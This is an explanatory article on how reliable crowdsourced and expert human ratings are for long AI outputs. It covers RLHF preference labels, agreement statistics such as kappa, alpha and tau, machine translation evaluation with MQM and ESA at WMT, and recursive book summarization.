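# Quality of crowdsourced human preference labels for long model outputs

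## Preference labels, agreement and the ways a rater can miss part of a text

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a rater judged best. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels to evaluate and train their models. In evaluation, if raters mostly pick model A's responses over model B's, A counts as the better model. In training, developers use the labels in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a second model, called a reward model, to the labels so that it can give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

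Many of the labels come from crowdworkers, who take short labelling jobs through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without training in the subject of the text. An expert annotator is a rater with professional knowledge of the subject or the task, such as a translator, physician or researcher. A crowdworker may judge a short answer to an everyday question as well as anyone. With a ten-page research report, however, the rater may see only part of the text, skip part of it, or lack the knowledge to check it, and nobody can tell from the label alone whether any of these happened.

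### From a prompt to a reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its preference labels. A crowdworker typed a message to a model, asking for help with anything that could be done through text alone. The worker then saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, marked how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

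De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, later showed items from that dataset to new raters. In one item, a user wants interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then discusses using mayonnaise as a weapon. The rater chose the mayonnaise response, perhaps because it was funnier, because it ended by offering more recipes, or because the rater's attention had drifted. An ordinary preference dataset keeps only the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response, so nobody can recover the reason from it.

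Engineers next build the reward model by altering a language model so that it outputs one number instead of text. They train it on many comparisons until it usually gives the chosen response the higher number. The wider the gap between two numbers, the greater the predicted chance that a rater would pick the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which a worker had marked the weakest possible preference and weighted the rest equally. During RLHF, the reward model scores each new response in place of a person, so any habit the raters shared can spread to text that no rater saw.

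In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a variant of this procedure for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI screened and trained about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them, so skimming one response makes eight labels less reliable.

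Both procedures use whole-response ratings, in which the rater gives one overall choice or score for a complete response (some papers call this "coarse"). The alternative is sentence-level rating, in which the rater judges each sentence or small unit separately ("fine-grained"). In multi-label annotation, a rater can give one text several labels for faults or qualities, such as marking a translation as both inaccurate and clumsy.

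### Three causes of a partial view

A rater has a partial view when they base their judgment on only part of the text or its context. This has three different causes, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The labelling task may show raters only a portion of the document or conversation, called a text window. Even careful raters cannot read the rest, and only the task's designer can fix this.

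A rater may also skip part of a text that is entirely on the screen. De Langis and colleagues found that raters disproportionately skip the later parts of responses. A bigger window does not reduce skipping and might encourage it.

A rater can also read every word and still lack the earlier conversation, the source document, or the subject knowledge needed to judge the text. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler who saw only the prompt might misjudge what the customer wanted. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. Dead links are very easy to detect, so this case falls somewhere between being unable to check and not bothering to.

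Researchers often can't tell which cause is responsible. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 responses, and a language model assessed the same responses using much the same instructions. When the researchers inspected cases where the workers and the model disagreed, they tended to side with the model. They suggested that the workers may have had limited knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each task. More time wouldn't supply the missing knowledge, and the study was not set up to separate the two explanations.

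Some disagreements come from taste rather than missed information. Two people can read a pair of cover letters in full, know everything relevant, and still disagree because one of them likes a brisk tone. A practical test is to supply the missing text, source or fact and see whether the rater's choice changes. If it does, the first label probably came from a partial view.

Taste also includes how much weight a rater gives to each quality. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference probably came from workers weighing the two qualities differently, rather than from missing part of the text.

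### What agreement statistics measure

Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, different raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest version is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters match. It is easy to understand but can make labels look more reliable than they are, because two raters who chose by flipping coins would agree on half of all pairs of outputs on average.

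Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the longer response 70% of the time. If they chose independently at these rates, they would both pick the longer response on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both pick the shorter on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. If each rater had picked the longer response half the time and they still agreed on 70% of pairs, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.40.

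Raters (or reward models) have a length bias if they favour longer responses more than the quality of those responses warrants. Kappa can't establish this, since the longer responses might really be better. Kappa also depends on how the researchers code the choices. The 58% chance agreement comes from coding them as "longer" or "shorter". If the researchers instead code them as "left" or "right", and shuffle which side the longer response appears on, each rater picks left about half the time. Chance agreement then drops to 50%, and the same choices give a kappa of 0.40. A reader therefore needs to know how the choices were coded to tell whether a published kappa discounts a shared preference for length.

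Krippendorff's alpha is based on a similar idea but uses disagreement instead of agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with scales on which 6 against 7 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 7. This suits crowd data, where each worker labels only a few items. In *HumanAgencyBench*, which collected an average of 5.2 assessments per response, alpha was 0.320 between each worker and the mean score of the other workers, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' mean score. Both values are based on scores for single responses, so they shouldn't be compared with percentage agreement on pairwise choices.

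Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of item pairs that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two labelers rank four responses and differ only over which of the middle two is better, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for fully reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

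All four statistics compare raters only with one another, so they can't show whether the raters are right. Two workers who both prefer the response with the dead links agree perfectly, though both have rewarded a falsehood. Bai and colleagues give a starker example, which Anthropic researchers wrote by hand. A user asks how the US presidential election works. One response admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is fluent and detailed, but says that there are 270 electors in total and that a candidate needs 250 to win (the real figures are 538 and 270). Reward models fitted to crowdworkers' labels strongly preferred the second response. Whether a bare "I don't know" should win is debatable, but the second response is factually wrong, and raters who can't check the facts could prefer it unanimously.

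Reading only part of a response can raise or lower agreement between raters. If every rater reads only the opening paragraph, agreement may well rise, because they are all judging the same short text. If one rater stops at the second paragraph and another reads to the end, agreement will probably fall. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that any rater read the whole response.

### How often raters agree, with others and with themselves

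The usual reference points come from the 2022 InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. The contractors who produced the model's training labels agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, whose labels were not used in training and who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2020 summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, in which researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time.

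Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, which they called poor. The figure doesn't measure agreement among crowdworkers, and it comes from about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspected were a bad sample. They had picked their regular workers for how well the workers wrote in conversation, without checking how closely their labels matched anyone else's.

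None of this applies directly to long outputs. De Langis and colleagues drew 1,000 items from the helpfulness half of the Bai dataset, excluding the longest tenth, and the chosen responses averaged 142 words. Response quality also matters. Bai and colleagues expected the best response to become harder to pick out as responses improve, and models have improved a great deal since 2022.

People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one response "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

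The sample is tiny, with 75 choices from ten people. A standard 95% interval around the 68.0% runs from roughly 57% to 79%, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because that interval treats the choices as independent. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but one group has only 29 cases, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The setting was also unusual. Participants judged answers to their own questions, the model had written some of those answers with access to their personal details, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. The result is provisional until someone runs a larger test on ordinary long responses.

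Taken at face value, though, the 68% figure suggests that inconsistency could explain the older figures. If each person has a settled preference for every pair but departs from it one time in five, through haste or mood, their answers in two sittings match when both follow the preference or both depart from it. This happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Two different people with identical preferences and the same inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. On those assumptions, agreement in the high sixties could occur even if raters had the same tastes and read the whole text, although skipping different paragraphs on different days would be one way for a person to be inconsistent.

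### What researchers leave out when they describe the rating task

A reader needs to know what the raters were shown to judge whether a partial view affected their labels, and published papers seldom give enough detail to tell. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from 9,172 papers at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 and coded 284 of them by hand. All 284 were from 2024 or 2025 and included human evaluation of free-form text, excluding translation and code. The researchers checked each paper for 20 details that affect whether another team could repeat the evaluation, and gave credit for any information at all.

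| Detail of the rating task | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | 52% |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 46% |
| Platform used to recruit raters | 35% |
| Image or code of the rating interface | 28% |
| Any procedure to ensure label quality | 22% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
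| Filtering of bad labels, such as attention checks | 6% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report about 15 or 16. Small differences between rows mean little, because the coding relied on human judgment. In a check of just five papers, the contributing coders matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51.

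For long texts, the most serious omission is the interface. A screenshot can show whether raters saw the complete response or only part of it, and whether the source document was beside it. Guidelines can show whether the researchers told raters to read to the end. Nearly three quarters of the papers included neither an image of the interface nor its code, and almost half included no guidelines. Many of those teams may have shown their raters everything, but readers cannot tell.

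A paper could report all 20 details and still leave open how much of the text raters read, because the details don't include how much of it they saw or how long they spent on it. A screenshot shows only what was displayed, so learning what raters read requires recording them as they read.

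## Translation: crowdworkers against professional translators who mark each error

Researchers have tested the effects of expertise and of seeing only a small part of the text most directly in machine translation. A qualified rater can check a translation against its source line by line. Researchers can also include a professional human translation among the machine translations and see whether raters recognise it as better. Much of the material comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Since 2006 its organisers have collected translations of the same texts from many systems and had people judge them, and other researchers have rated some of those translations again under different conditions.

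In most of these evaluations, raters score each translation rather than choosing between two, but they can end up with an incomplete view in much the same ways.

### One sentence or the whole article

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues reported that a Chinese–English system had reached parity with professional translators on news articles, meaning that their average scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The raters were bilingual crowdworkers who scored one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that scoring sentences without context had hidden a real difference, so they retested the translations with professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*

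Each translator saw a human and a machine version and chose the better one or called a tie. They did this for 55 whole articles and for 120 single sentences in random order. Four translators also saw the Chinese source and judged which version conveyed its meaning better (adequacy). Four others saw only the English versions and judged which was better English (fluency). These are the counts after the researchers removed attention checks and some compromised sentence ratings:

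| What the translators judged | Human version better | Machine version better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 22 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 57 |

On adequacy, raters preferred the human translation in 86 of the 189 sentence comparisons that weren't ties (46%), not significantly different from an even split. For whole articles, raters preferred it in 104 of 178 (58%), a significant majority. The raters were professionals both times, so expertise can't explain the change. A rough test of the difference between 46% and 58% gives a p-value of about 0.01, assuming the choices are independent.

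The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the sentence figures for adequacy come from only two translators. Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence choices of the other two, who may already have read the source articles. The remaining two did shift in the expected direction, choosing the human version in 49 of their 85 untied article comparisons (58%). The other two favoured the human version even for single sentences, by 98 to 76. This would be expected if reading the articles had helped them, but with only two people in each group, it could easily be a difference between individuals.

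Raters who see one sentence at a time can miss inconsistencies across an article. In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator always rendered the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine version called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" might well accept it, without knowing that the name changes elsewhere. Someone reading the whole article could reasonably wonder whether it is about three apps.

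Inconsistencies of this kind may be only part of the explanation. The machine loses only one comparison for a terrible sentence in the sentence task, but in the article task that sentence might decide the rater's choice about the whole text. Separating these explanations would require another group of raters to score single sentences with the rest of the article in view.

The result also reflects the technology of its time. The 2018 system translated each sentence separately, so inconsistent names across sentences were to be expected. Current language models can translate a whole document at once, which should make such errors rarer.

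The translators often disagreed with one another. When judging the adequacy of whole articles, two translators gave the same label 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13. They seem to have been careful. The researchers had scrambled the words of some translations as a check, and the translators failed to reject the nonsense in only 1 of 40 articles and 5 of 128 sentences. But nobody had told them how to weigh one kind of error against another, and they differed in how often they called ties. One translator called none in 50 articles, while another called 15.

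### Marking and weighing each error

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to list errors instead of giving an overall judgment, using an adapted version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from European research projects. The rater highlights each error in a segment of one or more sentences and gives it a category and a severity. This is a form of multi-label annotation, which researchers have also used to judge summaries and medical answers part by part.

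The main error categories are accuracy (such as mistranslation or omission), fluency (such as grammar or spelling), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. An error is major if it could confuse or mislead a reader, minor if a reader would notice it without being misled, and neutral if it only reflects the rater's preference.

The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0 for a neutral one. Freitag and colleagues reduced it to 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and gave a flat 25 to any segment too garbled for the rater to pick out separate errors. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the worst possible score.

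Suppose a rater finds one major accuracy error in a segment, the wrong date for a meeting, and two minor style errors, both clumsy phrases. The rater's score for the segment is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. If two other raters give it 5 and 6, its final score is the average, 6. A system's score is the average over all its segments, and lower is better.

The weights involve a judgment about what matters. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. A translation with one wrong date therefore scores the same as one with five clumsy phrases. Many readers would disagree with that weighting, but they can see it, whereas a preference label doesn't show how the rater weighed one kind of error against another.

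### Changing the rater and the method separately

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. They used 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments, each with ten translations, most by machines and the rest by humans. Three professional translators, drawn from a pool of six for each language pair, marked the errors in each segment.

They also collected simpler ratings on a scale from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 ("perfect"), once from crowdworkers and once from a separate pool of professional translators. Together with WMT's official scores, this gives four rankings of the same translations. The table shows some of the places that changed most, along with the human translations:

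| Translation | Official WMT | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, Human-A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| English–German, Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
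| English–German, Human-P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English–German, OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Kendall's tau roughly measures how closely each full ranking matches the MQM ranking. For Chinese–English, tau calculated from the published places is 0.00 for the official ranking (which covers nine of the ten translations), 0.20 for the crowdworkers and 0.98 for the professionals using the 0–6 scale. For English–German, the figures are 0.29, 0.82 and 0.96.

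The crowdworkers who used the 0–6 scale saw each source segment beside its translation and could scroll to read the rest of the document, just as the professionals could. The difference between the two groups therefore did not come from a narrow view of the text like the one in the 2018 experiment. However, nobody reported whether the crowdworkers did scroll.

The scores suggest that the crowdworkers missed errors. Their averages for the ten English–German translations all fell between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowdworkers' averages were bunched near the top of the scale, whereas careless clicking would have pulled them towards the middle. Freitag and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Castilho and colleagues that crowdworkers tend to accept subtle errors that professional translators don't. The crowdworkers may have failed to recognise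 errors or read too quickly to notice them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The comparison is also confounded because each segment got one crowdworker rating but three professional ratings, which makes the crowd rankings noisier. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching a tau of 0.9 with their full ranking takes 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The crowdworkers supplied 1,418 and 2,000. The estimates are only a guide, since they apply to MQM and a particular way of choosing sentences, but they suggest that 2,000 ratings might have given an unreliable Chinese–English ranking even if the crowdworkers had been as good as the professionals. Drawing one professional rating per segment at random and ranking the systems again would be a fairer test. For English–German, where there were probably enough ratings, the crowdworkers' ranking came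 reasonably close to the professionals'.

The official rankings are a separate case because they did not come simply from crowdworkers who saw the source text. The official English–German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and they placed Human-P last. The crowdworkers on the 0–6 scale did better, placing it fifth. Linguists had produced Human-P by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could, and Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, the preference isn't confined to crowdworkers. The official English–German ranking may also have been affected by sparse data, since segments received an average of 0.47 ratings each and the organisers had different documents rated for different systems.

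The official Chinese–English raters were crowdworkers, but they judged each translation against an English reference translation, without seeing the Chinese source. Human-B's ninth place therefore reflects the missing source as well as any lack of skill among the raters. A good translation can look wrong to them if its wording differs from the reference.

The rating method affected the rankings much less than the choice of rater did. Professionals who gave each translation a single score from 0 to 6 ranked the ten translations almost exactly as other professionals did by marking errors. A developer who only wants to know which system is best may not need the error lists.

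For individual segments, the professionals' 0–6 scores agreed less closely with MQM scores, with a tau of only about 0.5. A system's rank is based on an average over hundreds of segments, so individual misjudgments can cancel out. When developers collect only one preference label per pair of responses, there are no other labels to offset a mistake. The near-perfect system rankings are therefore a poor guide to how reliable one professional's preference label would be.

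### How much raters can judge without the source

Human and machine translations differed mostly in accuracy. In the English–German data, 24.2% of accuracy errors were major, against 1.8% of fluency errors. Machine translations lost about 4.3 times as many points as human translations for mistranslation, but only about twice as many for awkward style. This suggests that a rater who can't compare a translation with its source will miss many of the important errors.

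Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had four professional translators rate complete English–Portuguese documents, first without the English source and then with it a week later. The average ratings barely changed. One system got 3.8 out of 5 both times, and a better system got 4.7 and then 4.6. The researchers reviewed all 333 errors and judged that raters could detect 325 (98%) from the Portuguese alone.

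Context helped raters a lot in spotting errors. In a travel review of the Great Wall of China, one system translated "wall" with three different Portuguese words, one of which means an interior wall. A rater can see that something is wrong without knowing English, but needs to read more than one sentence.

However, translators don't always detect the errors they are able to detect. Without the source, translators each marked between 6 and 46 errors in one set of texts. The translator who had marked 6 marked 17 once the source was available. A fluent sentence that leaves out a warning or changes a number will often look fine without the source. The study covered 124 source sentences and four professional translators, who could guess what the English probably said. It suggests that experts can cope without the source in ordinary texts, but leaves open whether crowdworkers can.

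### The case for crowdworkers

According to Läubli and colleagues, Graham and colleagues compared crowdworkers with experts on translations from WMT's 2012 evaluation and concluded in 2017 that, with proper quality control, crowdworkers alone can evaluate machine translation systems. The English–German crowd rankings from 2020 give this conclusion some support, and the cost savings are large enough to make relying on crowdworkers attractive.

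Läubli and colleagues had two replies. First, the 2012 systems predated neural machine translation. Non-professionals can notice that a sentence is gibberish, but errors are harder to spot in the more fluent neural output. Second, the "experts" in the comparison were computational linguists who developed translation systems and may not have been skilled translators, so agreement with them wouldn't show that crowdworkers match translators.

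Quality control may not solve the problem either. WMT's official scores for 2020 had already been quality-controlled, yet the official Chinese–English ranking bore no overall relation to the MQM ranking. These filters remove raters who click at random, but the remaining raters can still lack the source text or fail to recognise a subtle mistranslation.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), had crowdworkers listen to translations instead of reading them. Repeated audio runs matched each other more closely than repeated text runs. But the results confirmed that crowdworkers rank human translations lower when they differ from the reference, and favour literal machine translations.

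Both sides can be right about the systems they studied, because crowdworkers can probably rank systems when the differences are large and obvious, but become less dependable as the translations improve. Comparisons between language models now more often involve good outputs whose differences are harder to see.

### A cheaper way to mark errors

WMT has moved to professional translators who see the source text, which raises the cost. According to the MQM guidelines that Freitag and colleagues used, three annotators cost roughly one US dollar per segment in total, so evaluating ten translations of 2,000 segments would cost about $20,000. Few people have MQM training, and there may be nobody available for some languages.

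Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise in *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), which WMT adopted the same year. In ESA, the rater highlights each error and marks it as major or minor, without choosing a category. A special tag covers omissions, since there is no text to highlight. The rater then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100, with the marked errors still visible.

MQM penalizes long texts more than short ones of the same quality. A passage with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and a passage twice as long with the same error rate gets 20. The limit of five errors per segment doesn't really fix this, because errors after the fifth add no penalty. ESA's overall score avoids the problem because the rater can judge how much the errors matter in a text of that length.

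Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English–German translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation, one of them human, using 207 segments from each. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM. The ESA raters were bilingual speakers or translators and earned half as much per hour as the MQM specialists. ESA and a new round of MQM each ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as WMT's own MQM scores.

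Agreement between different raters was also higher with ESA, with a correlation of 0.48 between two groups' scores, against 0.28 for MQM. This comparison somewhat favours ESA, because its two groups used the same interface and the two MQM groups didn't. When the same annotators repeated the work two months later, ESA had the higher ordinary correlation (0.40 against 0.19), but MQM did better on a version of Kendall's tau (0.21 against 0.15), and none of the figures in either comparison is high.

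In the same experiment, professionals who followed the same method on the same text marked very different numbers of errors. WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, and the new MQM annotators marked 0.53. When the new annotators repeated the task after two months, only about 29% of the errors overlapped at all with errors they had marked the first time. A passage with no marked errors may therefore still contain some.

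Some of the missed errors were blatant. The researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM annotators marked the nonsense 76% of the time and ESA annotators 56%. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so they often noticed the damage without marking it. The remaining misses were probably lapses of attention, since all the annotators could see the document and spotting random words takes no expertise. In a follow-up questionnaire, the annotators' main complaint was that some documents were too long to evaluate.

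### What WMT does now

In its 2025 evaluation, WMT used ESA with professional translators for most language pairs and MQM for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers cut documents to at most 12 source sentences to keep the MQM annotators from tiring. They divided literary texts into chunks of that size and treated each chunk as a separate document. So even expert evaluation again limited how much text annotators saw at once, though they saw much more than a single sentence. An annotator working on one chunk of a story might not know that a character had a different name three chapters earlier.

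Limiting how much of each document raters score can also make statistical sense. Freitag and colleagues found that, with a fixed total of 900 ratings, system rankings were more accurate when raters scored three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they scored longer stretches of fewer documents. This works for ranking translation systems if raters can still read the surrounding text, but it works less well for judging whether a long document is coherent.

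Annotation time and agreement varied widely between languages in 2025. The ESA annotators took an average of 23 seconds per segment for English–Ukrainian and 101 seconds for English–Italian. Where there was more than one annotator, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. Neither the time annotators spent nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

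The correlation of 0.96 is probably so high partly because the systems varied widely in quality. Average scores for the Egyptian Arabic translations ran from 78.5 down to 0.9 out of 100, and raters will give similar scores when some translations are good and others are unusable. For English–Chinese, the ten best systems all averaged between 83 and 89, and the correlation was 0.23. Agreement tends to fall as the outputs become more alike in quality, even if the raters are just as skilled.

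The human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues note that these translations can contain errors and that the annotators' stylistic preferences may have played a part. Researchers can therefore no longer treat a preference for the human version as a sign that their raters are doing well, as they could in 2018 and 2021. A rater who prefers the machine version may be correct, so researchers have to check the specific errors.

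For 2026, WMT (2026) chose a new version of ESA that shows several translations of the same document together. WMT also planned to include every system and to sample the weaker ones less and less as results came in. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese segments. Showing three translations together instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, because annotators read the source only once for all three. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale, but the gap between one annotator's repeated scores didn't improve (9.7 points with one translation and 10.5 with three).

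Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators marked fewer errors per segment when they saw three translations together (1.5) than when they saw one (1.9), and gave higher scores. They had expected that an error in one translation would help annotators find errors in the others. Annotators who saw three may have stopped marking trivial faults once they could see the alternatives, or they may have read each translation less closely. The counts alone aren't enough to tell which set of annotators read more carefully. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three, but the scores around it were close.

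## Book summaries, long summaries and medical answers labelled in parts

When a text is too long to judge comfortably, researchers can divide it and have raters judge the parts. Each rater then has less to read and can check it more closely, but can miss faults that only show across several parts. Researchers have tried this approach with summaries of whole novels, summaries of a few hundred words, privacy policies and answers to patients' questions.

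### Comparing summaries of one piece of a book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, with an average length of over 100,000 words. Ideally, a person would read each book and then compare two summaries of it. But labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as they needed to summarize one short piece. The researchers therefore divided the job:

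1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words). A typical book gives about 200 passages.
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also receives as many of the earlier summaries as will fit, so that it has some of the story so far.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 consecutive summaries, and the model summarizes them together. This leaves about 20 summaries.
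4. The program joins up to eight of those at a time and the model summarizes again, until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes three rounds of combining in total.

Labelers could give feedback at any step. They read the text the model had to summarize, then picked the better of two summaries. For the original passages, a comparison took only about 1.8 minutes, partly because labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage and had to read it just once. They looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points, and judged each summary relative to its length so that a 200-token summary wouldn't beat a 100-token one just by containing more.

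These labelers had more support than typical crowdworkers. OpenAI trained them and paid them by the hour, and a second labeler often gave them detailed feedback.

The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used it to train the summarizing model one step at a time. No reward from the final summary reached the earlier steps.

Labelers had to judge each summary only against the text the model was given. In the later rounds, that text was a set of model-written summaries. If one of those named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the name counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original book when the input was confusing, but decided against it because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens, and because it would have complicated their software and made the labelers' job harder.

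### What people who had read the whole book noticed

To test the finished system, the researchers had two labelers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Each labeler wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's summary from 1 to 7.

The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summaries were better. This is slightly above the 73% to 77% that Ouyang and colleagues found for InstructGPT's much shorter responses. But the book summaries came from models that differed greatly in size and training, so many of the comparisons may have been easy. It is also unclear whether reading the whole book improves agreement, because there is no matching figure for labelers who compared pieces. In the combining steps, agreement fell when labelers found the input summaries less coherent.

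Raters scored summaries of whole books significantly lower than the summaries from any single step. Errors accumulate from step to step, and only someone who has read the book can see all of them. For instance, if the passage summaries and each of three rounds of combining preserved 90% of what mattered, the final summary would preserve only about 66% (0.9⁴), even though every step looked good.

A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but the model's average score was well below the human average.

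The pieces of a summary could contradict each other, as in the model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*. In the novel, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost, while her best friend Mo survives and investigates. In the summary, Mo dies in the first paragraph and then notices her mother standing alone at a wedding in the last. Readers of the book gave the summary an average of 2 for overall quality and 1.5 for accuracy. A labeler who saw only the wedding might have accepted that sentence, since nothing in it looks wrong on its own.

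Confusion between characters was the most frequent and severe problem that labelers reported. Other errors occurred because the model wrote each summary with little context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same passage could easily make the same mistake.

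The model also left out things that mattered to the book as a whole. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues expected similar problems with mystery novels, where an early detail may only turn out to matter much later, and with resentment that builds through moments too small to appear in any chapter summary. In both cases, the summary of the whole book could be bad even if the summary of each part was good.

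More feedback on the later steps didn't help. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first round of combining did about as well as one trained on every step. The final model trained on every step was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor input summaries had made the later comparisons noisy, but they had no good explanation for the decline and couldn't rule out a bug. Feedback from people who had read the book might have worked better, since the labelers in the later rounds had only read summaries of it.

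Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into pieces, but people still need about 12 hours to read it.

### Checking a summary clause by clause

Another way to divide the work is to show raters everything but have them judge one small unit at a time. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LONGEVAL* on faithfulness, meaning that the source document supports everything in the summary. Of 44 earlier papers with human evaluations of long summaries, 37 used whole-response ratings.

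The researchers used 120 summaries, some of the plots of science fiction stories (from the SQuALITY dataset) and others of biomedical papers (from PubMed). The summaries averaged a little over 200 words, and the sources ran to several thousand. For the sentence-level ratings, they split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, because a single sentence often made several claims. Three freelancers marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. Three other people gave each summary one overall rating.

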